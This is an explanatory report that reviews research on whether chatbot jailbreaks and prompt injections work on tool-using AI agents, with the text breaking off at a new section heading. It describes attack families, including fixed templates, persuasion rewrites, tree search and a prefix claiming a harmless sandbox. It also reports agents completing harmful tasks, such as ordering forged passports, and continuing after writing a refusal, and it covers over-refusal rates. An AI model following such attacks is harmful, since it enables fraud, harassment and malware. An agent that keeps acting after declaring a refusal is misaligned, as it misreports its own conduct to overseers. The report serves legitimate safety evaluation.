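# Do Jailbreaks Written for Chatbots Still Work on Tool-Using AI Agents, and Does Adding Components Multiply the Risk?

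## What counts as jailbreaking an agent

A jailbreak is an input that leads an AI language model to break an explicit safety rule it would otherwise follow. Researchers and hobbyists developed the best-known jailbreaks against chatbots, which take in a message and return text. The harm from a jailbroken chatbot comes from what it writes, such as instructions for making a weapon or a convincing fraudulent letter. Companies now also run the same models as agents, which work in a loop of choosing tool calls, reading the results and continuing. A tool call is a structured request, such as to send an email or run code, that ordinary software executes. A jailbroken agent can therefore write the fraudulent letter, look up the victims' addresses and send it to them.

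### How models learn to refuse, and how attackers get round it

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and at that stage little stops it from answering harmful requests. It learns to refuse in later training, when developers add example conversations in which the assistant declines. They also collect pairs of answers, have people mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the model towards those. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict people's preferences, and the language model then trains against its scores. *RISA* (2026), a paper on correcting refusals, explains that direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model and learns directly from the pairs.

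Refusal training gives a model a learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, which no software enforces. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models to refuse, using three methods: fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning for each safety decision, and preference optimisation. The method changed how the models computed a refusal internally. None of the methods met all three of the researchers' goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits.

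Strengthening refusal also causes over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the rules permit. According to *RISA*, a small amount of safety data makes a model safer, but too much makes it refuse safe prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) traces many of these errors to overgeneralisation from words or topics. A model that overgeneralises might refuse to answer a question about killing a stuck print job.

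Attackers exploit gaps in safety training, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives two reasons for these gaps. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for being both helpful and harmless, and an attacker can write a request, often with a role or a hypothetical setting, that leads the model to put helpfulness first. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model can read rare languages, codes and odd formats that hardly appeared in its safety training, so it may understand a harmful request written in one of them without recognising that it should refuse.

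Chatbot jailbreaks fall roughly into four families. A static template is a fixed wording or encoding that an attacker wraps around any harmful request, without adjusting it to the model's replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested several kinds, including ciphers, splitting the request into pieces and a stock role-play. In persuasion, the attacker rewrites each request individually, using techniques that work on people, such as an appeal to authority, but makes only one attempt and uses no feedback. In adaptive search, the attacker, usually another language model, reads the target's refusal and rewrites the prompt, either one version at a time or across a branching tree of candidates. This is the most common form of adaptive attack, meaning any attack that someone revises in response to the target's refusals or defences.

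An optimised suffix is a string of characters at the end of a request that an algorithm repeatedly changes, keeping the changes that make a compliant answer more likely. The usual method needs access to the model's parameters. In a systematization of research on jailbreaking agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that these strings can become less effective on models with a different architecture or on closed commercial models. The families of jailbreaks overlap. Role-play, for example, appears in both Franco's list of static templates and the list of persuasion strategies, and the two uses differ in whether the wording stays fixed from one request to the next.

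### The agent loop

Imagine an AI office assistant with tools to search the firm's files, read web pages and send email. An employee asks it to find the contract with the firm's printing company, check the printing company's website for price changes, and email a summary to a colleague in accounts.

The scaffold is the software and prompts around the model that make it an agent. It first gives the model the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the three tools and the employee's request. The model replies with a tool call to search for the contract. The scaffold, not the model, runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then calls a tool to fetch the printer's web page, and the scaffold fetches the page and adds that too. On the third pass, the model calls the email tool with the recipient and body filled in, and the scaffold sends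 the email. Finally, the model tells the employee that the job is done.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the loop in one line:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

At step t the model f produces an action aₜ, which may be a tool call or a message. The action depends on the user's request p, the trajectory Trₜ₋₁ (every earlier action with its result) and the memory Mₜ, which lasts between sessions and in this notation includes the system prompt. The tilde means that the model samples its action, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. The office assistant keeps nothing from earlier jobs, so its M holds only the operator's instructions. It is close to the minimal agent that *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses in its experiments, which is an off-the-shelf model with a set of tools and no planning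 module or memory.

Two features of the loop matter for safety. First, an email sent on the third pass stays sent, whatever the model writes afterwards. Second, the employee's request, the contract and the printer's web page all reach the model as text in one context, although very different people wrote them. Agents routinely read untrusted text, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that current models do not reliably separate it from trusted instructions.

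### Jailbreak and prompt injection

That weakness makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. Writers have long confused prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained of seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still described the two as "often conflated".

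They differ in who supplied the hostile text and whether the agent broke an explicit safety rule. Mia and colleagues record the route by which an attack enters (a user's prompt, retrieved content, memory, a tool's output, another agent's message) separately from the attack's purpose, and they count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy of the model or the agent. For the office assistant, these two distinctions give four combinations.

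| | The assistant breaks a safety rule | The assistant breaks no safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| The employee writes the hostile text | The employee talks it into emailing threats to a colleague: a jailbreak | The employee talks it into writing poems, against the operator's instruction to stick to office work: neither |
| An outsider writes the hostile text | Hidden text on the printer's website gets it to email threats: a prompt injection and a jailbreak | Hidden text gets it to praise the printer's new brochure in its summary: a prompt injection only |

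Many authors call the poems "direct prompt injection" because the user's text overrides the operator's. This report uses "prompt injection" alone to mean the kind that arrives in content the agent reads.

The threats that start on the printer's website are hard to classify. A definition based on who the attacker is would not count them as jailbreaking, since the jailbreaker is typically the user, and this employee asked only about prices. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by the attack's objective, and observes that the two often compound, because an injection that takes over an agent may go on to cause unsafe tool use. Both labels seem right here, because the agent wrongly took orders from a web page and then did something it should have refused to do for anybody.

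Praising the brochure involves only one of those failures. The request is harmless in itself, so a model whose training made it refuse every harmful request could still follow it. A high success rate for such injections is therefore not evidence that jailbreaks work on agents.

Some outside instructions are not attacks. An agent asked to follow a recipe should obey the line about oven temperature, even though a stranger wrote it. Siu and colleagues therefore call an instruction an indirect injection only if it comes from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This definition correctly excludes the oven instruction, but it also excludes one of their own examples of a security violation, in which a recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They consider this a violation because only the user should choose the card, yet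 paying for the ingredients does serve the task. Whether an instruction is part of the task the user delegated can be a matter of judgement, even with a complete record of the run.

A user can also give the agent text that someone else wrote. For example, an employee may paste in a stranger's email that contains orders for the assistant and ask for a reply. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, summarises how AI companies' own documents rank the channels a model reads. In that ranking, text that a user quotes inside a message has no authority, the same as a web page or a tool's output. So the supplier of hostile text is whoever wrote it, regardless of the channel it came through.

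Researchers disagree most sharply over which rules count. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training. Siu and colleagues limit the term to goals the agent should refuse in every context, such as making a biological weapon. In their view, a customer who gets a service agent to reveal a secret pricing method has committed a direct prompt injection, because an internal auditor might legitimately ask for the same thing. Mia and colleagues also count violations of an agent's explicit safety policies. Under this wider definition, if the office assistant's operator forbids it to send staff medical records outside the company, an employee who persuades it to do so has jailbroken it. The model's training may not cover that transfer, and a personnel officer at another firm might send such a file to an insurer every week. The wider definition suits agents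 better, since the harm often depends on whose data it is and where it goes. It must be limited to explicit safety policies, or breaking any house rule, including the one about poems, would count as a jailbreak.

The words "would otherwise follow" add a last condition, that the assistant would refuse the same request made plainly. If it emails threats as soon as an employee asks in plain language, it is seriously flawed, but nobody has jailbroken it, because it had no resistance to overcome. Experimenters can't tell the two situations apart if they report only how often a jailbreak succeeded and don't also test the same requests in plain form.

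### What the measures count

The commonest measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a study counts as successful under its own definition of success:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts × 100%

Attack success rates (ASRs) from different studies are seldom directly comparable, because studies differ in what they count as a success and what they count as an attempt. Mia and colleagues ask a language model to judge whether the final response gives meaningful help with the harmful request. Franco uses five judge models from five companies and requires four of them to agree that a response is harmful. This stricter standard can sharply reduce the number of successes. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of those that a quick automatic scorer had flagged for one combination of model and attack, though it confirmed 93.8% for another. Franco also counts attempts where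 others might count requests, so one harmful request under six different encodings adds six to the denominator.

The refusal rate is the share of responses that decline the request. A high rate is good on harmful requests, but on permitted ones the rate measures over-refusal. Mia and colleagues measure over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test set whose harmless questions contain alarming words, and they count partial refusals as refusals. A low ASR means little without the over-refusal rate, because two of the sixteen defences they tried cut the ASR on XSTest's harmful prompts to 0% but also refused all 250 harmless ones.

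The harm score, another measure for agents, shows how much of a harmful task the agent completed, from 0 to 100%. It comes from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025), a set of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools. Each task has a list of conditions, for example that the agent called the right tools in the right order or that an email went to the right address, and an agent earns partial credit for meeting some of them. Most conditions are mechanical checks, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic.

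These measures can give opposite results for the same run. Suppose an employee wraps a static template around a request to find a colleague's home address, email her a threat that mentions it, and send the address to a second person with an invitation to join in. The task has four conditions: a search of the staff files, the correct address, a threatening email to the colleague, and the email to the second person. The assistant meets the first three conditions, then stops, and its closing message reads, "I can't help with harassing a colleague."

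A judge who sees only that message records a refusal and a failed attack. But the harm score is 75%, because the run met three of the four conditions, and the colleague has received the threat. Late refusals occur in practice, so Andriushchenko and colleagues run their refusal judge over all of an agent's messages. Gupta and colleagues inspect the tool calls directly. They wrote twenty fixed rules that flag forbidden calls, such as a request for protected data or an attempt to skip an approval, and they score a run as unsafe if any rule fires, whatever the model wrote alongside. Explaining why a model's words and actions differ in this way requires separate evidence about how models learn refusal.

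An agent can also fail to carry out a harmful request without refusing it. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, start on a harmful task without objecting and then write a respectful message where the task called for an insulting one. That run doesn't count as a refusal, but its harm score is low. The harm score also falls when an agent is willing but unskilled, so it reflects both obedience and skill. To separate the two, the benchmark pairs every harmful task with a harmless version of similar difficulty.

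### Two meanings of "still work"

"Do chatbot jailbreaks still work on agents?" can mean either whether an old attack succeeds against an agent at all or whether the agent is easier to break than the same model in chat. These two questions may need different evidence.

Suppose a hypothetical model complies with 5% of plain harmful requests in chat, and with 30% once the attacker adds a jailbreak template. As an agent, the same model carries out 40% of the matching plain requests and 45% with the template. The agent is less safe than the chatbot with or without the attack, but the template adds only five percentage points to the agent's rate, against 25 in chat, so attributing the agent's 45% to the jailbreak would be misleading. A second hypothetical model refuses nearly every plain request in both settings, but with the template it complies 60% of the time in chat and 20% as an agent. The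 old attack still works on this agent, though less often than in chat. Distinguishing these patterns requires measuring the compliance rate in chat and as an agent, each with and without the attack.

Comparing agents with chatbots also requires matching tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote chat-only counterparts for 76 of their 110 basic tasks. Gupta and colleagues gave a model each request in three forms (plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure) and measured how often a request that the model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Their match is imperfect because only the tool versions name particular tools, so the wording changes along with the setting. Comparing a chat ASR with an agent's harm score is even less sound, because one bad reply counts as success in chat, whereas an agent has to complete several steps and may refuse or make a mistake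 at any of them.

The word "old" is also somewhat imprecise. A template that dictates the format of a written answer fits badly with a model that should be calling tools, and Andriushchenko and colleagues changed theirs slightly to mention tool calls before testing it on agents. A template with a small edit like that is still recognisably the chatbot's template. If the attacker instead keeps rewriting it until the agent complies, it has become an adaptive attack, and its success is poor evidence about the original wording.

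## The first experiments that moved chatbot jailbreaks to agents

In October 2024, two groups of researchers published tests of whether a model that refuses harmful requests in chat also refuses them when it controls tools. Studies of coding agents and of teams of agents followed in 2025. AI companies have since released several generations of newer models, so the figures from these experiments are dated, but surveys of agent security still repeat them.

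### AgentHarm

For AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote ten base tasks in each of 11 categories of harm, including fraud, harassment, drugs and terrorism. They made four versions of each of these 110 tasks, varying whether the task spelled out all the details and whether it named the first tool to call. Each of the resulting 440 tasks needs two to eight different tools. They kept 30% of the tasks off companies' public interfaces so that no developer could train on them. The main results come from 264 public tasks, made up of four versions each of 66 base tasks.

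The simulated tools are very simple. The search tool, for example, is a short function that returns a prepared list of sites if the query contains the right word, and the email tool sends nothing. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the tasks easier and less realistic. The agent is a plain loop around the model, with a system prompt to call every tool it needs and not ask the user questions.

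The researchers tested 15 models from five companies, first with no attack and then with one attack template. Andriushchenko had developed the template for chatbots, and the group tuned an edited version of it mainly on one practice task. Every model got the same wording and one attempt per task. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger and email an order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, refused the plain request and scored 0. When the template preceded the request, the model searched, opened two of the sites it found, took an address from its results, sent the order and received full marks.

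Across the public tasks, the template raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7% and cut its refusal rate from 85.2% to 16.7%. The harm score rose from 48.4% to 72.7% for GPT-4o and from 15.7% to 56.1% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini refused only 3.5% of the tasks with the template, so its lower final score is due more to weaker skill with tools than to caution. On the withheld tasks, the template also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score, from 12.0% to 68.9%.

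The template did not work on every model. Claude 3 Haiku refused more often with it than without it, and its harm score fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. Llama-3.1 405B's harm score stayed at 4.3%. Mistral Large 2 had the highest harm score without any attack, 82.2%, and refused about 1% of requests. The template could hardly raise that score, so the model's high score under attack is weak evidence that the jailbreak works.

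A second attack, forcing the model to reply with a tool call, has no equivalent in chat. Some companies offer developers this setting, which leaves the model less room to begin with a refusal. The setting alone tripled Claude 3 Haiku's harm score, from 11.1% to 33.9%, although the same model had withstood the template.

Some jailbreaks get a model to comply but also make its work worse, so Andriushchenko and colleagues checked whether the jailbroken agents were still competent. They compared each model's score on the harmful tasks it did not refuse under the template with its score on the harmless versions of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82.0% on the harmless ones, and GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. If the template had confused the models, their scores on the harmful tasks should have been far lower. The comparison is too rough for a gap of a few points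 to mean much, because a model may tend to accept the easier tasks. With no attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.0% on the few harmful tasks it accepted, which is higher than its score on the harmless set.

Attackers do better when they can retry a task. The researchers let the models' answers vary at random, ran each task five times with the template and kept each task's best score. GPT-4o's average rose from 70.7% for a single run to 83.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 65.1% to 79.7%, and Mistral Large 2's from 67.4% to 90.8%.

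A simple defence also greatly reduced the harm scores of some models. When the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt to refuse malicious or illegal requests, GPT-4o's harm score under the template fell from 72.7% to 9.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.7% to 29.4%. Mistral Large 2's barely changed, from 80.5% to 79.5%. With the instruction, Mistral Large 2 refused 32.7% of plain requests but none that used the template, so in this case the template was overcoming resistance. The researchers had tuned the template without this instruction, and they note that a revised template might get past it. They report these results only for harmful tasks, so we can't tell from them how much over-refusal the instruction causes.

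### The same requests in chat

Those scores do not compare agents with chatbots. To make that comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues gave four models chat-only versions of their tasks, with and without the template, and reported refusal rates. The table below converts those rates to the share of requests each model did not refuse.

| Model | Chat, plain request | Chat, with template | Agent, plain request | Agent, with template |
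|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 68.2% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 27.3% | 11.4% | 70.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.8% | 0% | 13.6% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.4% | 27.3% | 18.2% | 9.1% |

All four models accepted more plain requests as agents than in chat, but the differences are small for the three Claude models. Every percentage in the table is a whole number of 44ths, so the figures probably come from 44 tasks. If so, each Claude model's gap is three tasks.

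The template had a different effect on each model. It added about 41 percentage points to GPT-4o's rate in both settings, so the agent was less safe than the chatbot by about the same margin with or without the attack. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it added 23 points in chat and 59 for the agent, so an attack written for chatbots worked much better on the agent. With Claude 3 Opus the template failed completely in chat but worked on some agent tasks, while Claude 3 Haiku was harder to jailbreak as an agent than as a chatbot. If the researchers kept their edits about tool calls in the chat tasks, the template may also have suited chat less well than the original would have.

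### Browser agents

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks on them and types into forms. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) built one from each of eight models, using the open-source scaffold OpenHands. Their test set, BrowserART, has 100 harmful behaviours, 54 of them from two existing chatbot test sets. Each behaviour has a chat version and a browser version. For example, a chat request to write a blackmail message became a request to write one and send it to a given address. Most of the browser tasks ran on imitation websites. For the 23 that needed the real internet, the researchers watched the agent and stood ready to step in.

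An attack counted as successful if the model attempted the harmful behaviour, even if it caused no harm. Each model received the plain request in chat and then as an agent. The plain request counted as the first of five attacks. The other four were a fixed prefix, two fixed suffixes that earlier researchers had found by optimisation against other models, and rewrites by hand. The experimenters tried these four only on behaviours that the agent had refused when asked plainly, so the later columns in the table include the earlier successes.

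| Model | Chat, plain request | Agent, plain request | Agent, plus fixed prefix | Agent, plus human rewrites | Agent, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 74% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 67% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 25% | 48% | 65% | 74% |
| o1-mini | 5% | 24% | 25% | 84% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 22% | 37% | 70% | 75% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 13% | 18% | 63% | 66% |
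| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 11% | 11% | 40% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 2% | 10% | 12% | 73% | 75% |

In the most quoted result, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 12% as a chatbot to 74% as an agent, without any jailbreak. The other models also complied more often as agents, though most of their rates stayed at or below 25%.

Kumar and colleagues tested some simple explanations for the gap. One was that agents have to read very long inputs, so they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of the chat requests. This weakened refusals slightly in Gemini and not in the other models. A later version of the paper, first released as *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), adds a test in which the models received dummy tools and the browser wording but no browser scaffold. They refused about as reliably as in chat, so the changed wording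 probably doesn't explain most of GPT-4o's gap. The researchers suspect that companies had done little safety training in full agent settings.

The 100% rate for GPT-4o means that at least one of five methods worked on each behaviour. For most of the models, old, fixed jailbreak wording accounts for little of the final rate. The prefix tells the agent it is in a sandbox where its actions affect nobody, which was true on the imitation websites. It added 20 points for GPT-4o but at most 5 for o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3 Opus and Llama. The suffixes added up to 15 points for GPT-4o and no more than 3 for Claude 3 Opus.

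Human rewriting did far more, raising o1-preview's rate from 13% to 63%. The researchers wrote three new versions of each request instead of applying a fixed template, and used them for the requests that had failed. Their strategies included hiding the harmful part in innocent material. These strategies come from work on chatbots, so the result shows that chat techniques carry over to agents when a person adapts them to each task.

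BrowserART has no figures for the same attacks in chat, so it can show that they work on browser agents but not whether they work better there than in chat. Some of the agents wrote that they could not help and then carried on with the task. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) similarly describes a newer browser agent that posted a spam review and then declined to post it.

### Coding agents

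The figure of 1.6 comes from *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that write and run software. It asked seven models to produce malicious programs, again inside OpenHands, and checked in turn whether the agent complied, whether the code was harmful, whether it was free of syntax errors, and whether it ran to the end. When the agents started from an empty folder, they complied with 61% of requests on average, and 58% of requests led to harmful code, but only 27% led to harmful code that ran. Counting refusals alone would therefore have overstated the rate of working malware more than twofold.

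To compare agents with chat, the researchers sent the same requests directly to the models, using only the explicit ones, which openly state the malicious purpose.

| Model | ASR without the agent | ASR with the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 15.0% | 0.44 |
| o1 | 10.0% | 18.8% | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 63.8% | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3% | 26.3% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Large | 32.4% | 57.5% | 1.78 |
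| Llama-3.1 70B | 53.8% | 60.0% | 1.12 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.0% | 72.5% | 2.07 |

The 1.6 figure is the mean of the seven ratios, which gives a lot of weight to models with low starting rates. The average success rate rose from 31% to 45%, a factor of 1.4. GPT-4.1 looked safer in the agent setting because in many runs it stopped to ask for clarification, got no answer, and wrote no code.

The scaffold is a likely cause of the general increase. Saha and colleagues describe runs in which the model first refused and OpenHands then sent a scripted message telling it to continue. The model made a new plan, reframed the request as an educational demonstration and built the program step by step. In chat, the refusal would have ended the exchange. Part of the 1.6 therefore reflects software automatically prompting a model to continue after it has refused, and the success rate can differ between scaffolds.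 With GPT-4.1, explicit requests succeeded 15% of the time in OpenHands and 29% in SWE-Agent.

Saha and colleagues call their requests jailbreaking prompts but say they used no jailbreak strategy. The prompts come from RMCBench, an existing collection of requests for malicious code, as *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) also notes. A second group of prompts comes closest to a jailbreak, because it describes what the program should do without using words like "attack". That change raised GPT-4.1's success rate as an agent from 15% to 49%, and o1's from 19% to 65%. Saha and colleagues left these prompts out of their comparison with chat.

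The agents complied more often when the folder already held part of the malicious program. The average success rate was 71% when the agent had to complete a single file and about 75% when it had to fill in one function of a larger project. There is no chat result to compare with the 75%, and a person could paste the same unfinished code into a chatbot. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) nevertheless puts the 1.6 and the 75% in one sentence, as if wrapping a model in an agent led to both. As with AgentHarm, an added instruction helped. Telling the agent to check the request and the folder for possible harm cut compliance on the larger projects by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of five models, but barely changed it for Qwen3-235B.

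### A penetration test of two frameworks

The last of the early studies, *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, describes a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. In December 2025, Nguyen and Husain (2025) reported testing a mock university information service run by a team of seven agents. They built the service in two multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, and tried 13 attacks on each version with each of five models, for 130 runs in all. The agents rejected 41.5% of the attacks overall, 52.3% in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI.

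The models hardly differed. Amazon's Nova Pro rejected the most attacks, 12 of 26, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 2 rejected the fewest, ten each. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of two is too small to rank the models. The frameworks differed more, with 34 rejections against 20. Nguyen and Husain attribute this gap to how agents hand work to each other. In AutoGen, an agent must choose to transfer a task and passes on the whole conversation, whereas in CrewAI a coordinator hands out subtasks, often in its own words. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary these features separately.

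The study is hard to use here because of its definition of success. Of the 76 successes, 47 came from attempts to learn the names, instructions or tools of the agents in the team. Revealing those can help an attacker, but it is not in itself a jailbreak. Another five came from a scenario described in the paper as a request for legitimate student data. An attack also counted as a success even if an outside safeguard stopped it or the agent made up its answer. Grok 2, for example, invented the contents of a web page that did not exist. In another run, the same model actually wrote and ran code to reach a cloud provider's private credentials service, but the attempt failed because the test machine was not in that cloud.

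The penetration test is good evidence that careless agent systems are easy to attack. But all 130 runs used agents, so it adds almost nothing on whether chatbot jailbreaks transfer. Nguyen and Husain rely on an earlier report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, for the claim that a model carries out attacks as an agent that it refuses in chat. But that report's main finding is that most of the weaknesses come from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, which ordinary software can have too.

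### How much the early results settle

Jailbreaks written for chatbots could succeed against agents. One lightly edited template, tried once per task, got several of the leading models of 2024 to carry out long harmful tasks competently, and it also worked on withheld tasks. Different attacks succeeded in the browser tests. But the attacks did not always transfer, and their success depended on both the wording and the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more vulnerable to the AgentHarm template than to the browser prefix, and a few models resisted fixed wording almost entirely.

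It is less certain whether agents were easier to jailbreak than the same models in chat. When harmful requests included no jailbreak, all four models in AgentHarm's chat comparison complied more often as agents, as did all eight in BrowserART and six of the seven coding models. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites another study in which a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, while the model alone refused them all. The two best-known figures, the rise from 12% to 74% and the factor of 1.6, both come from requests without jailbreaks, so they don't show that jailbreaks work better on agents. Only AgentHarm's chat comparison tests the same jailbreak in both settings, and there three models were easier to jailbreak as agents and one was harder.

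Models with stronger defences against jailbreaks in chat also seem to be safer agents, even if they lose some of that protection when acting as agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, found a correlation of 0.72 between models' AgentHarm results and their resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. The uncertainty range is very wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two measures partly overlap in what they test.

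The simulated tools should have little effect on refusal rates, because a model that refuses usually does so on reading the request, before any tool has returned anything. They affect the harm scores more, since real websites are messier and a real forger may not reply. A model might also comply more readily if it guessed that it was in a test, which would make the measured compliance rates too high.

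A more serious problem is that the chat and agent prompts were imperfectly matched. Kumar and colleagues dealt with this best, by giving the browser wording to models that had tools but no browser scaffold. They found that tools alone changed little, which is hard to reconcile with AgentHarm, where a plain tool loop was enough to raise GPT-4o's acceptance of harmful requests from 27% to 50%. AgentHarm's system prompt included an instruction to finish the job without asking questions, which may explain some of the difference, but neither study isolated its effect.

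The judging also favours a finding of harm in agents. A judge decides whether a chatbot's single reply is harmful, but a browser agent had up to ten steps, and one harmful action among several refusals could count against it. This is a fair way to measure danger, but part of the gap comes from the agent having more chances to fail. Kumar and colleagues checked the judgments by hand and found errors in both directions, though they thought there were too few to change the main result. GPT-4o's gap of 62 points could remain even if a good many judgments were wrong, but the nine-point gap for Claude 3 Opus is less certain.

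The main limitation of these results is the age of the models. The AgentHarm and BrowserART experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and even the December 2025 penetration test included 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AgentHarm tasks have been public since 2024, so developers could have trained models against them or against the template. The template's success rates therefore don't indicate how often the same wording would work on a model released in 2026.

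## How well current models resist the same attacks

Static jailbreak templates now fail almost completely against at least two leading models in chat, but attacks rewritten for each request still succeed several per cent of the time. Tests of recent agents have mostly used other attacks, such as plain harmful requests, long conversations and false claims of permission, so the chat and agent results should be considered separately.

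### Three Claude models in chat

The clearest chat results come from Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco attacked three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. An open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, wrote the attacks. Franco used a version that does not refuse requests.

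Franco used six static templates, one-shot persuasion and two kinds of adaptive search. In iterative refinement, the attacker revised a single prompt up to 12 times, and in tree search it developed several versions over at most three steps. A fast scorer flagged possible successes, and the five-model panel confirmed or rejected them under its four-vote rule.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
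|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The static templates succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5, in 46,956 attempts on each. Each request appeared in six versions, so an attacker who tried all six could succeed more often than the per-attempt rates suggest. Even if every success involved a different request, the templates would have worked on only about 1.0% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was not tested on the templates, so its resistance to them is unknown.

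Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the weakest against the two attacks that all three faced. Most of the difference came from persuasion. A single rewrite with no feedback did almost as well as a full tree search against Fable 5.1, but it hardly ever worked against Fable 5.

That ranking depends partly on how often each model replied. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of these attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to only 56%, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates of 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The persuasion rates still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. Franco therefore sees a real loss of resistance to persuasion in Fable 5.1, and attributes much of Fable 5's apparent strength against tree search to its empty replies.

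Some of the empty replies may come from safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the Fable models have extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Franco did not set out to test these safeguards, but if they were active on the interface, they could also help explain why persuasion and tree search succeeded on only 0.3% of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 and 1.2% to Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8.

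Another weakness of the comparison with Fable 5.1 is that Franco tested it months after the other two models, with a newer attacker model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have improved every attack about equally, yet persuasion became 18 times as successful as against Fable 5 and tree search less than twice as successful. On child-safety requests, tree search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This argument is only partly convincing, because a stronger attacker might help persuasion most, since persuasion gets one attempt and tree search can recover from a poor first draft. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

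The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must call a reply harmful. Opus 4.8 was the weakest model when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 was the weakest when the rule required three or more. Fable 5 was the most resistant under every rule. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, called 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four ranged from 58% to 67%, so the four-vote rule often required all four of the other judges to agree.

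All these rates are probably too low, because the panel never saw successes that the fast scorer had missed. Franco also read a small sample of confirmed replies from Fable 5.1. About a fifth of them opened like a refusal or a warning but then gave the harmful content.

Tree search seems to succeed more by rewriting the request than by reacting to refusals. About half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, before the attacker had a refusal to respond to. These attacks worked because, unlike a static template, they were written for the particular request, often with a plausible professional setting.

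The models were also weakest on different subjects. When attacks combined persuasion with tree search, Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7%. A model's overall attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to its risk in any particular use. A model that is weak on ransomware may be more dangerous as a coding agent than one that has a higher overall rate but is weakest on psychological manipulation.

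### Spreading a harmful task over a conversation

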